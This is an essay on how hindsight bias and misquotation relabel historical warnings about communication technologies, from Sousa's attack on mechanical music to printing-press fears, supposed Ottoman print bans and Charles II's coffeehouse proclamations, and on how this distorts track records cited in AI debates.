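# How hindsight relabels old fears about communication technologies, and how this distorts the track record cited in AI debates

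## What a track record of warnings is, and how hindsight can change it

People have publicly warned that new communication technologies, from the printing press to social media, would damage morals, politics and knowledge. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now count how many of those warnings came true and how many failed, and they use this count, the *track record*, to judge the warnings about AI. Somebody decided whether each warning came true after the event, sometimes a century later, and often without going back to the original wording.

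People cite the same old warning about recorded music both as a mistaken prediction and as a correct one. The American composer and bandmaster John Philip Sousa (1906) attacked player pianos and phonographs in a magazine article, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*. He wrote that once families could have music without practising, it would be "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely". The podcast host Jason Feifer (2018), in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, cites the article as a fear that proved "laughably wrong". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2008) interpreted Sousa as fearing a nation of passive consumers, and told the audience at a talk on his book *Remix* that "he was right; that's who we did become".

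Scientific American published two different judgments of old fears about music technology within about half a year. In *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?*, Deni Ellis Béchard wrote of Sousa that "the fear wasn't misplaced". In the later article, *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, Steven Melendez wrote that the worst predictions "did not fully come true".

### The parts of a warning

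A *warning* is a dated public claim that a technology will cause a stated harm. It has five parts: who made the claim, when they made it, which harm they expected, how large they expected it to be, and by when they expected it. Sousa's article includes four of the five parts, some more than once.

Sousa had money at stake, because American law did not entitle composers to payment when a company put their tunes on a paper roll or a disc. He admitted to being "swayed in part by personal interest". Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, places the article in a campaign for the copyright revision of 1909, though he allows that Sousa may have been sincere about amateurs. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it has no bearing on whether children stopped practising the piano.

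We need the date to know which technologies the warning was about. In 1906, "mechanical music" meant player pianos and phonographs, and household radio was more than a decade away.

Sousa does predict many harms in the article. His main fear was that automatic instruments would replace cheap pianos, violins and banjos in the home, and that children who could hear music without study would become indifferent to practice. Amateurs would then vanish, and music teachers would lose their living. He also thought the country band was "apparently doomed to vanish", and he expected composers to stop writing if nobody paid them. His predictions vary in severity, since he says in one place that amateurs will disappear "entirely" but in another foresees only "a marked deterioration" in music and taste.

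He set no deadline beyond "simply a question of time," so a reader in 1920 or 1950 could not check his prediction, and a defender can always answer that the time has not yet come.

A warning is *borne out* if the stated harm occurred and the technology caused it at least partly. The second condition is usually harder to establish, and people already disagreed about it in this case in 1906. Sousa mentions a writer in the London *Spectator* who blamed the decline of home music in Britain on young women's new love of athletics as well as on the phonograph. Sousa doubted that athletics mattered much in America, where girls had long taken up sport and still made progress in music. Even a perfect yearly count of amateur pianists would not by itself settle who was right about the cause.

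### Two arguments from history

Some people argue that every earlier medium was met with alarm, that the alarms came to nothing, and that the present alarm will probably come to nothing too. Others argue that earlier critics described the harm correctly but nobody acted, so people should act on the present warnings before the harm arrives.

Feifer makes the first argument cautiously, writing that current fears may yet prove justified, "but the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong". He bases this on years of reading, with a collaborator, old predictions of doom about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted". People take an innovation for granted when its harms were small or when they have got used to the harms, so even before anybody labels the fears, the choice of cases makes them more likely to look unfounded.

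People have long noticed that these fears recur. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) quotes a 1935 passage in which Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, called radio only the latest invader of the home. She wrote that film, the automobile, the telephone, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had frightened parents in much the same way. A list like hers shows that parents worried, but not whether they had good reason to, and both arguments depend on whether they did.

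### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Anyone who judges Sousa's warning today knows what became of recorded music. That knowledge can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, first published in 1975, describes three experiments on this bias.

In the first, students in Israel read accounts, each about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know well. One was about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas were few, but brave and at home in the mountains, while the British suffered from the climate and their officers learned caution only after defeats. Fischhoff randomly divided the readers into five groups. One got the account and a list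 of four possible outcomes. The other four got the same, plus a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome in light of the account, in percentages adding up to 100.

For the war in Nepal, with 20 English-speaking readers in each group, the average estimates came out as follows:

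| Outcome | Estimate by readers without an outcome | Estimate by readers who believed this outcome had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran this design six times on four events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in every one, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. It rose whether the reported outcome was true or false. Measured in odds, the increase was larger for outcomes that the uninformed readers had thought unlikely.

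Readers' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. In a Hebrew-speaking group, readers who weren't told the outcome rated the relevance of the officers' learning caution late at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Fischhoff concedes that this need not be an error, because news of a result can teach a reader something about how colonial wars tend to go. His other two experiments mostly rule out this explanation, because they asked questions that students should have answered without using the result. In the second, 80 students learned an outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of uninformed readers. In the third, students had to guess how other students,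 who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had learned an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

The third experiment comes closest to the task of judging old warnings, which requires working out what somebody could reasonably have expected at the time. Hindsight also distorts memory. Fischhoff summarizes a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the rest. So a person who claims to have seen a technology's harms coming may be sincere but mistaken.

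FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a substantial mean effect of 0.60 on a standardized scale. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found hindsight bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and that other disciplines have implicated it in problems of medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and historical analysis. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might help.

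Applying Fischhoff's findings to Sousa's readers is an inference, since Fischhoff did not ask anyone to grade an old warning, but it seems fairly safe. Readers will find Sousa's alarm silly if they think of the amateurs who still play the piano, and prescient if they think of living rooms where no one plays. Either way, they can pick out the sentences that fit, much as Fischhoff's readers did with the officers' caution. Orben remarks that parents' old fears of radio addiction seem amusing now, while similar fears about phones and social media influence policy. Still, an effect of about ten percentage points cannot turn a failed forecast into a successful one. The bigger distortions come from changing the wording of the warning, the list of things that count as harm, or the explanation of why a harm did not arrive.

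### The forms of relabeling

*Relabeling* means giving a past warning a verdict, "panic" or "vindicated", that its original wording and the evidence do not support. ("Panic" here echoes the sociologists' term *moral panic*, for public alarm out of proportion to the threat.) It takes several forms:

- Misquoted or invented fear: the words that people now cite differ from the original, or nobody ever wrote them.
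- Value reversal: the forecast was accurate, but later generations welcome what the forecaster feared and file it as a panic.
- Averted harm: people acted on the warning, the harm did not occur, and the warning now looks mistaken.
- Normalized harm: the harm occurred but became so familiar that nobody counts it any more.
- Loose vindication: people credit a vague or different warning with a harm that came later.

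Value reversal, averted harm and normalized harm make more warnings look like panics. Loose vindication makes more warnings look like successes, and misquotation can do either.

Misquotation has made Sousa's phrase "human phonographs" count both against him and in his favor. Feifer writes that Sousa thought the next generation would evolve into them. Sousa actually asked a conditional question: if children hear only phonographs in infancy, will they not sing in imitation and end up as human phonographs? Béchard in Scientific American also turns the question into a forecast, but gives Sousa credit for it. Feifer ends with Sousa "eventually" allowing his music onto records, implying that he had changed his mind. But Sousa's name was already in the record catalogues in 1906, and his article mentions this. Melendez in Scientific American argues that the old fears were wrong because player pianos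 did not put concert pianists out of work, but Sousa had expected "the professional executant" to survive. Melendez's point about music teachers, made in the same sentence, does count against Sousa.

Value reversal requires people to welcome the loss that a warning predicted, and someone did so within weeks of Sousa's warning. Warfield quotes a reply from Paul Cromelin, vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, who thought it unlikely that mediocre pianists would vanish but said it would be a good thing if they did, because it would rid homes of "the horrors of scales and exercises". If the amateurs had vanished and the public had come to share Cromelin's taste, a later writer could have called Sousa's accurate forecast a panic.

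The warning about unpaid composers may be a case of averted harm. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that piano rolls were not copies under copyright law, and the next year Congress required royalties for rolls and records. Composers kept composing, but they had also composed before 1909 without such royalties, so it is doubtful that the law kept them from stopping. A claim of averted harm needs its own evidence, because otherwise any failed warning could be excused this way.

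Béchard's case for Sousa is that many families once made music together and the custom has faded, a loss that few people would now list among the harms of technology. That would be a normalized harm if it happened as he describes and if recordings were part of the cause. He gives no figures for the decline and does not separate the effect of the phonograph from that of other changes in family life since then.

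Lessig's verdict that Sousa was right seems to rest on a loose match between the warning and what happened. He credits Sousa with foreseeing a century in which a professional elite made the culture and everybody else consumed it, and his evidence includes the fact that ordinary people in the 1930s did not make films or start radio stations. Sousa's article is about music and does not discuss film. Lessig also makes a narrower claim that fits the warning more closely, that fewer people played and sang at home, but he asserts it without measuring it.

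A warning can also be partly right, and then neither label fits. Sousa could not imagine a machine's performance inspiring a student to acquire technique. He was wrong, since player pianos gave the young Fats Waller and Duke Ellington inspiration and practice, as Melendez notes, and Béchard's stepfather learned a song on the guitar at age 11 by listening to a record. Amateurs have not disappeared entirely, but playing at home may well have declined, and recordings are plausibly part of the reason. Even that finding depends on the year someone checks it. Lessig thought the decline was real for the twentieth century, but by 2008 he believed the internet was bringing amateurs back.

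## Fears about the printing press, 1450 to 1700

Scribes copied nearly every European book by hand until Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, which he was doing by the early 1450s. By 1500, printers had set up shop in more than two hundred European towns. Lists of past technology fears usually put print near the top, but they often name the wrong people or misstate what people asked for.

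### What contemporaries feared

Johannes Trithemius, the Benedictine abbot of Sponheim, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 to persuade monks to go on copying. He expected text on parchment to last a thousand years and printed paper about two hundred. He also thought printed books were careless in spelling and appearance, and he valued copying as a spiritual exercise that kept monks from idleness. He did not want printing stopped, so it was not hypocritical of him to have the treatise printed in 1494. His forecast about paper was wrong, since paper copies of Gutenberg's Bible are still legible after more than five and a half centuries.

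TriQuarterly's *Information overload, a history* quotes the historian Ann Blair, who says that around 1500 humanists complained that printers rushed out texts for profit without checking them, and that the mass of new books drew readers away from the ancient authors. Erasmus of Rotterdam wrote in his *Adages* that printers filled the world with books that were "foolish, ignorant" and worse, including impious and subversive ones. He was criticizing how badly the trade was run, and in the same essay he praised the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius for building a library without walls.

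Popes and kings feared that printing would spread heresy and sedition. In 1515, two years before Martin Luther's theses against indulgences, Pope Leo X issued a decree on printing at the Fifth Lateran Council. In it he credited printing with many benefits but complained that printers were selling books with errors against the faith and attacks on people of rank. From then on, a bishop or inquisitor had to approve a book before anyone printed it, and offenders risked a fine, a year's suspension from the trade, excommunication and the burning of their stock.

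Francis I of France went further. After Protestants put up placards against the Mass in Paris and other towns, he forbade the printing of any book in his kingdom on pain of death in January 1535, and then backed down within weeks. In England, Henry VIII required a licence for new books from 1538, and Mary I gave the London stationers a monopoly in 1557, citing seditious and heretical books as her reason. (English proclamations against false news came later.)

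### Conrad Gessner and the abundance of books

Conrad Gessner (1516–65) was the city physician of Zurich and a scholar who catalogued plants, animals and books. In his *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545), he tried to list all known books by authors who wrote in Latin, Greek or Hebrew. In its preface, he complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and the learned to solve the problem (quoted in Blair, *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, 2003). He also deplored "the silliness of useless writings", a phrase that *Too much publishing* (2026) quotes from Blair's later book.

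He worried that scholars could no longer find what they needed, so he produced better tools. He followed the catalogue with a subject index, the *Pandectae* of 1548, in which he called indexes necessary for someone with so short a life and such varied studies. Three years later he told readers of his history of animals to consult it from time to time, because reading it from beginning to end would be "more tedious than useful". Madeline McMahon remarks that the catalogue was itself enormous and so added to the abundance of books.

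Gessner was not hostile to the press. *Humanism and Printing in the Work of Conrad Gessner* (Blair, 2017) shows that he hailed printing, together with libraries to keep the books, as crucial for passing learning on to the distant future. He earned part of his living from publishing. He also used his books much as people now use social media, to ask readers across Europe to contribute to his ongoing research, advertise forthcoming volumes, and revise his ideas from one edition to the next.

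Popular lists present Gessner as an opponent of reading. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, describes him worrying in 1565 and "claiming that reading could be 'confusing and harmful.'" The date is twenty years too late, and may have come from the year of Gessner's death. More importantly, Gessner applied the two adjectives to the number of books, not to reading. Vaughan Bell had already partly changed the meaning in a 2010 *Slate* article. He wrote that Gessner found the overabundance confusing and harmful "to the mind", and that he might have been the first to raise the alarm about information overload (passage reproduced in Paul's Newsline, *Making the Rounds. A Brief History of Media Technology Scares*, 2010).

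People worried about the number of books long before Gutenberg. In the thirteenth century, Vincent of Beauvais gave "the multitude of books" as one of his reasons for compiling an encyclopedia. Earlier still, Seneca mocked people who owned more books than they could read.

Gessner's complaint is hard to count in a track record because it describes conditions in 1545 and makes no forecast. The French scholar Adrien Baillet did make one, in 1685. He feared that the daily growth in the number of books would reduce later centuries to a state as barbarous as the one that followed the fall of Rome, unless somebody separated the useful books from the rest. Baillet was compiling a multi-volume collection of judgments on authors to do this sorting, so he had a personal interest in his warning, as Sousa had in his.

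The number of books did keep growing. A typical French royal magistrate owned about 60 books in the late fifteenth century. Montaigne owned about a thousand a century later, which was exceptional, and Montesquieu owned more than three thousand in the early eighteenth century. No new dark age followed. Scholars had meanwhile produced bibliographies, book reviews, dictionaries, encyclopedias and more thorough indexes, and Blair argues that the sense of overload drove much of this work.

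That is probably not an averted harm in Baillet's sense, because several of these tools date from the thirteenth century and nobody has shown that learning would have collapsed without the new ones. Many seventeenth-century scholars even blamed the tools, believing that learning had declined since about 1600 because students relied on reference works and shortcuts. Gessner's narrower complaint has held up better. *Too much publishing* cites him, along with a complaint from about 1520 and one by Leibniz from 1680, to argue that there has always been too much to read. People still have the trouble Gessner described but no longer blame the press for it, so it is a fair candidate for a normalized harm, though a mild one.

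### What the scribes of Genoa asked for

Magid also writes that a group of scribes "in 1474, petitioned the Republic of Genoa to outlaw the invention". Giuliani printed the Latin text of the scribes' petition from the Genoese state archive in *Notizie sulla tipografia ligure sino a tutto il secolo XVI*, with the government's reply of 11 May 1472. The date 1474 comes from Father Laire, an eighteenth-century French bibliographer who relied on a similar document in the archive of a noble Genoese family. Giuliani thought that Laire had misread the year or that the scribes had petitioned again two years later.

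The scribes complained that recently arrived foreigners were printing books of every kind and destroying the scribes' craft. They said that many poor citizens lived by copying in private, and that the printers paid no public charges and would leave with their money, as they had done elsewhere. They also said that if printing took hold, nobody would learn to write well any more.

They asked the government to bar the printers from certain titles, not to outlaw printing. The titles were breviaries, missals, psalters, books of hours, the standard Latin grammars, and a few school authors such as Aesop and Ovid. They wrote that these were few and of little value among the "innumerable and infinite" volumes that printers could produce. They also wanted the right to seize forbidden copies and have offenders arrested. The vice-governor and the council of elders passed the matter to the officials who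 reviewed guild statutes.

Historians disagree about how modest the scribes' request was. Staglieno, in *Sui primordi dell'arte della stampa in Genova*, called it a kind of settlement between two trades. He rejected the story, which bibliographers had taken from Laire, that Genoa had banished its first printers. He also found the contract by which two printers, one from Delft and one from Antwerp, went into partnership with three leading Genoese lawyers in February 1471, more than a year before the petition. Cavagna (2005), in *Tipografia ed editoria d'antico regime a Genova*, notes that the titles on the scribes' list sold quickly and reliably, and she thinks the scribes played down their value on purpose. It is uncertain whether the government granted the request in full. In her view, the scribes, who were also the booksellers, succeeded in restricting the printers by controlling what they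 could profitably sell and through which shops.

The scribes' forecasts were only partly right. The printers did leave, but most of them left poor. Cavagna counts three times within a few years when the owner of Genoa's first press had to give it up to pay debts, and after 1480 the city had no printer for more than three decades. One printer, Matthias Moravus, moved to Naples and did well there. Cavagna also notes that the common scripts of the chanceries broke up into personal hands during the sixteenth century, roughly as the scribes had feared. At least one member of the scribes' trade adapted. History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers* describes how Bartolomeo Lupoto, a bookseller who had dealt only in manuscripts, began to offer decorated printed books.

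Filippo de Strata, a fifteenth-century Italian friar and copyist, begged the doge of Venice to curb the printers. He said that printed books corrupted morals, but History of Information suggests that their low prices troubled him more, and notes that his plea had practically no effect.

### The vicar of Croydon

Writers on AI also quote a sixteenth-century clergyman, the vicar of Croydon. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* has him telling his flock, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." Later writers usually give the words to Rowland Philipps and place them in a sermon at Paul's Cross, the open-air pulpit beside St Paul's Cathedral in London.

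Philipps was a real vicar of Croydon. Inside Croydon's *Tudor vicar who stood with Thomas More against Henry VIII* (2023) describes him as a preacher to the king, canon of St Paul's and head of an Oxford college, who led the clergy's resistance to Henry's war tax in 1523. He was prominent enough to say such a thing and be remembered for it. But the remark comes from other people's reports, and without the text of the sermon we cannot tell whether he meant all printers or only those who printed heretical books.

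The vicar's wording also suits his opponents suspiciously well. John Foxe, the Protestant historian of the English martyrs, wrote in the 1560s and 1570s that the pope must abolish printing or printing would abolish him, a prospect that delighted Foxe. He and the vicar made the same forecast but wanted different outcomes, yet the vicar is the one who appears in lists of people frightened by a new technology. If "us" meant the Catholic clergy of England, the vicar had good reason to be frightened, because they lost their churches within about half a century. The Crown was mainly responsible for that loss, and how far print helped the Crown is a separate question.

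### Did Ottoman sultans ban printing?

According to many histories, Ottoman sultans banned the press because they feared its effects, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others have repeated this story in debates about AI. Kathryn Schwartz (2017) traced the story to its origin in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*. Blair (2023) recalls in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* that the work began when Schwartz, reading for a graduate exam, came across a casual reference to a 1485 ban by Sultan Bayezid II that she didn't recognize, though she knew many Ottoman decrees.

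Schwartz found evidence for only two Ottoman decrees about printing, and neither forbids it, though some sources mention as many as four bans. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their goods. In 1727 Ahmed III licensed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul.

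The story of the ban first appears in a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a Franciscan who had travelled in the region but knew no Arabic. Thevet claimed, without evidence, that Bayezid II in 1483 and his son Selim I in 1515 had forbidden their subjects printed books on pain of death. Blair calls him colorful and unreliable, and mentions that another man sued him for publishing an account of Brazil without crediting its real author. In Paris in 1535, France's own king had threatened printers with death.

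Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the language and had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, wrote that the Turks did not print their books, but that this was not "as is commonly believed, because they are prohibited to print". He said they wanted to protect the livelihoods of the copyists, whom he put at 90,000 in Constantinople. The story of a ban persisted nonetheless. *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (Blair and Zeghal, 2025) says it was useful both to Europeans who stressed Eastern inferiority and to Egyptian nationalists who hailed nineteenth-century printing as the start of a modern era. In the twentieth century, the historian Bernard Lewis gave the story authority in English and, through translation, in Arabic.

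Some restrictions did exist. Ahmed's licence excluded books of Islamic law, commentaries on the Koran, traditions of the Prophet, and theology. Müteferrika had left these subjects out of his application, presumably because he expected a refusal. The licence also appointed religious scholars to supervise the proofreading. The French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay reported in the sixteenth century that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal were printing in Istanbul in several languages "but are not permitted to print the Turkie or Arabian tongue".

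In *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), a blog post he later extended to discuss Schwartz's article, Pearse concludes from such evidence that there was "a ban in practical effect", whatever its legal form. He has a point about Nicolay, whose report is hard to explain if anyone could print anything. He also notes that few decrees of that age may have survived, so a missing one proves little. But a lack of printing is not in itself evidence of a ban. Nir Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* argues that Ottomans knew about print and chose to circulate their writings in manuscript. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s, which either the government or forgers may have produced.

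Calling the religious scholars enemies of the press is also misleading. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that they worked for it as proofreaders, editors and directors, and that two chief judges revived it after Müteferrika's death.

Blair and Zeghal write that Schwartz argues "there never was such a ban". Schwartz is more careful in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, writing that the sources now available "do not support the notion". That is enough reason to leave the ban out of a track record, and without it no sultan's fear of print can serve as an example of the harm done by excessive caution.

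### Print and the authority of the Church

There is good evidence that the fear that print would spread heresy was right. Towns with presses were also bigger, richer and more literate, so simply comparing them with towns without presses would prove little. Printing spread outward from Mainz, at first through people who had learned the trade there, and towns nearer to Mainz tended to get a press earlier. In *Printing and Protestants*, the economist Jared Rubin (2014) therefore used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it would have a press by 1500, then tested whether these predictions were associated with the city's later religion. By this method, cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

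The method works only if distance from Mainz affected a city's religion solely through printing, which is open to doubt. Most towns near Mainz were German-speaking, Luther wrote much of his work in German, and many of these towns were freer from central rule, which made it easier to change religion. Researchers can only partly control for such differences. Still, the effect is large enough that it would matter even if it were much smaller, and the mechanism is clear, since Luther's pamphlets could reach towns where he never preached.

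Leo X's fear came true, at least in part. It is also the clearest case of value reversal in the history of print. Protestants welcomed from the start what he dreaded, and most modern readers, Catholics included, regard the end of a single church's control over belief as a gain. Magid's series of panics includes the Church's worry that ordinary people would read the Bible and bypass the clergy, though this was one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

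### Witch-hunting manuals

Print also helped to spread witch trials, which hardly anyone today would defend. In the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), printed in the late 1480s, the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer argued that witches were real and organized, and explained how to find, question and convict them. In *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe*, Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024) matched the publication of such manuals to the timing of witch trials in 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679. Trials became more frequent after new editions of the *Malleus*, and a city was more likely to try witches once places nearby had done so. Historians estimate that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

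The study is observational, and books and trials may have influenced each other. Printers reissued what sold, and a manual for judges sells better when there are more trials. The *Malleus* went through many editions up to 1520, then none for about half a century, then many more from the 1570s, when persecution was rising toward its peak. The later editions may have been partly a response to the trials. Cities also influenced their neighbors, so trials could spread without further sales of the book. It seems reasonable to count print as one of several causes, but there is no good estimate of its share.

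None of the warnings described above covers this danger. Erasmus worried about foolish and impious books, and rulers worried about heresy and sedition, but the *Malleus* supported authority, and Kramer put a papal bull against witches at the front of it. The remedy of 1515, prior approval by a bishop, would hardly have stopped such a book. A track record made up of warnings leaves out harms that nobody predicted, so even a perfect count of the warnings would not measure how much damage a technology did.

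### The wars of religion

The French wars of religion and the Thirty Years' War, which together killed millions of people, are the largest harm that print might have caused and the hardest to attribute to it. Blaming print for them requires showing that print caused the Reformation and that the Reformation caused the wars. Rubin's study supports part of the first claim but doesn't test the second, because it measures the religion of a city, and a city could be Protestant without going to war. Doten-Snitker and her colleagues don't test the second claim either, since they measure trials, which courts also held in places at peace.

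Neither design could easily test whether printing caused the wars. Both compare hundreds of cities, but there were only a handful of major religious wars, and each involved cities with and without presses. Princes also fought over territory, taxes and succession, and sometimes allied with the other confession, as Catholic France did with Protestant Sweden. There is also no comparable Europe without printing to show whether the wars would have happened anyway.

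This affects how to classify Leo X's fear. Calling it a value reversal means assuming that what followed was mostly a gain, and therefore that print had little to do with the killing. If the wars are 
taken to vindicate him, he gets credit for a forecast he didn't make, since his decree
warned of errors in the faith and attacks on reputations but didn't mention war.

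## Fears about coffeehouses and false news, 1660 to 1700

London coffeehouses sold coffee for a penny a dish, and strangers of any rank could sit at one table, read the pamphlets and newsletters there, and argue about them. England's first coffeehouse opened in Oxford in 1650 and London's in 1652, and by 1700 London may have had a thousand. Charles II, who came to the throne in 1660 after a civil war and eleven years without a king, could control printers by licensing the press, but he had no comparable control over conversation or over newsletters that clerks copied by hand.

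### From proclamations to a ban

Before Charles II returned to England, the marquis of Newcastle advised him that political news "doth over heate your people extreamly". Newcastle wanted to forbid it so that everyone would talk of hunting and hawking instead. *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (Cowan, 2004) uses council papers and private letters to reconstruct what followed. Late in 1666, Charles and his chief minister, the earl of Clarendon, wanted to close the coffeehouses. William Coventry talked the council out of it by arguing that coffee brought in tax, that a ban would cause resentment, and that the king's own friends had spoken more freely in coffeehouses than they dared elsewhere.

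In June 1672 Charles issued a proclamation ordering his subjects not to spread "any false newes or reports" or meddle with affairs of state in ordinary conversation. Anyone who heard such talk in a coffeehouse had to report the speaker. The poet Andrew Marvell told a friend that he risked "making a breach in the commandment" by writing to him, but kept sending him news. Charles issued a similar proclamation in May 1674, which also had little effect.

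Late in 1675 an anonymous pamphlet appeared in the coffeehouses that accused people at court of scheming to bring in Catholicism and absolute rule. The House of Lords ordered copies burned, and booksellers more than doubled the price. On 29 December Charles II issued *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*. He called coffeehouses "the great resort of Idle and disaffected persons", where tradesmen wasted their working hours and people invented and spread "False, malicious and Scandalous Reports" about his government. He banned anyone from keeping a coffeehouse from 10 January and ordered magistrates to cancel every licence to sell coffee, chocolate, sherbet or tea.

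The owners petitioned Charles on 6 January. They had bought stock, signed leases and hired servants, and they held licences that magistrates had granted under an act of Parliament. They did not claim a right to talk politics in any of their petitions. The judges could not agree whether the king could revoke licences that were still valid, as many in the City of London were. On 8 January, two days before the ban was due to start, Charles let the coffeehouses stay open until 24 June. In return, the owners had to promise to keep out libels, stop scandalous talk and inform on offenders. Edmund Verney, a country gentleman, thought it would be better to close the coffeehouses than to make their owners "betray their guests".

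Cowan shows that this was a reprieve, though later writers often call it a withdrawal. Within days, officers arrested several people for seditious talk. Charles extended the reprieve in July 1676 and again in January 1677, when he warned that he could still end it. His council considered a general ban again in December 1679.

### False news that was true

The historian Markman Ellis points out that officials used "false news" for any news that did not come from the court and its letter office, even when it was true. In October 1676, an accurate report that the government was planning a naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers reached the London coffeehouses. The government gave up the plan because it feared the pirates had spies in the coffeehouses. The council questioned several coffeehouse keepers and warned them not to take in newspapers. The secretary of state then discovered that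 two clerks in his office had been supplying newsletter writers with sensitive foreign news.

Some of the hostile gossip also had a basis in fact. When England was allied with France in a war against the Dutch from 1672 to 1674, a government correspondent complained of anti-French propaganda in the coffeehouses. Charles did depend on loans from Louis XIV, as Abney (2023) notes in *Fake news, or the Horrid Popish Plot*. Charles objected to accurate reports that he wanted to keep quiet as well as to lies, so anyone who reads "false news" in these proclamations as "fake news" is testing a narrower warning than the one he gave.

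### Idleness and the decline of study

The Oxford scholar Anthony Wood asked in 1677 why "solid and serious learning" was declining at the university, and blamed coffeehouses, "where they spend all their time". *Social Networking in the 1600s* (Standage, 2013) quotes him and the lawyer Roger North, who made a similar complaint about Cambridge. The vice-chancellor of Cambridge required coffeehouse keepers to turn away students without a master of arts degree unless their tutors came with them.

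The king's complaint about tradesmen is hard to check, because nobody measured their hours. Many of them did business in coffeehouses, where merchants met and brokers sold shares and insurance. According to a 1657 tract, clerks and apprentices who used to start the day with ale or wine now started it sober. But coffee did not replace alcohol. Shapin (2006), in *At the Amsterdam*, cites a count of 447 taverns, 5,875 beer houses and 8,659 brandy shops in early eighteenth-century London.

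The evidence on learning is better. Bounadi and Oehlen (2026), in *Coffeehouses and the Rise of Science*, mapped coffeehouses, scientific instrument shops and the workplaces of applied scientists across London's 162 parishes, decade by decade through the seventeenth century. They counted as applied scientists people who taught mathematics, wrote about it or made instruments. After a parish got its first coffeehouse, the numbers of applied scientists and instrument shops rose and stayed higher. Using a model fitted to these results, they attribute 31 percent of London's applied scientists in the half century after 1652 to coffeehouses. That figure depends on the model, and coffeehouse keepers may have chosen parishes that were about to attract such people anyway. Demand for navigation and surveying was also growing.

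Wood could still have been right about Oxford. The increase came mostly among people with weak family ties to Oxford and Cambridge, so applied science may have grown in London while undergraduates neglected their studies. John Houghton, a fellow of the Royal Society, wrote in 1701 that an inquisitive man could get more from an evening in a coffeehouse "than he shall by Books in a month", which Wood might have taken as proof of his point. If university study did decline, Wood's warning is a candidate for value reversal, since most people now would gladly accept some decline in return for better instruments and more mathematicians. But Wood gave no figures, and Standage's evidence that coffeehouses helped science, including the argument that prompted Newton to write the *Principia*, does not show whether students studied less.

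### The Popish Plot

In September 1678 Titus Oates, a former naval chaplain with a record of perjury, swore before a London magistrate that Catholics were plotting to murder the king. He had invented the plot. By 1681 his story had led to the executions of at least 22 Catholics, and many more had died in jail. The authorities expelled Catholics from London and confiscated their weapons, and the House of Lords debated taking their horses.

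This false report disturbed the peace of the realm less than three years after Charles warned of such reports. The coffeehouses' role in it is less clear. According to The York Historian's *The ‘Popish Plot’* (2018), people commonly displayed pamphlets and illustrated broadsides in taverns and coffeehouses, so Londoners could hardly avoid Oates's claims. Cowan notes that Oates regularly held forth at the Amsterdam coffeehouse. Abney puts more weight on old fears of Catholics and on the courtiers, judges and politicians whose support made the story credible. She mentions newsletters and pamphlets, but not coffeehouses.

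Coffeehouses also helped the people who exposed Oates. The royalist journalist Roger L'Estrange, who publicized the flaws in Oates's evidence, was based at Sam's coffeehouse. He described the company there as "honest fellows" who met to confound the lies of the Whigs, the party opposed to the court.

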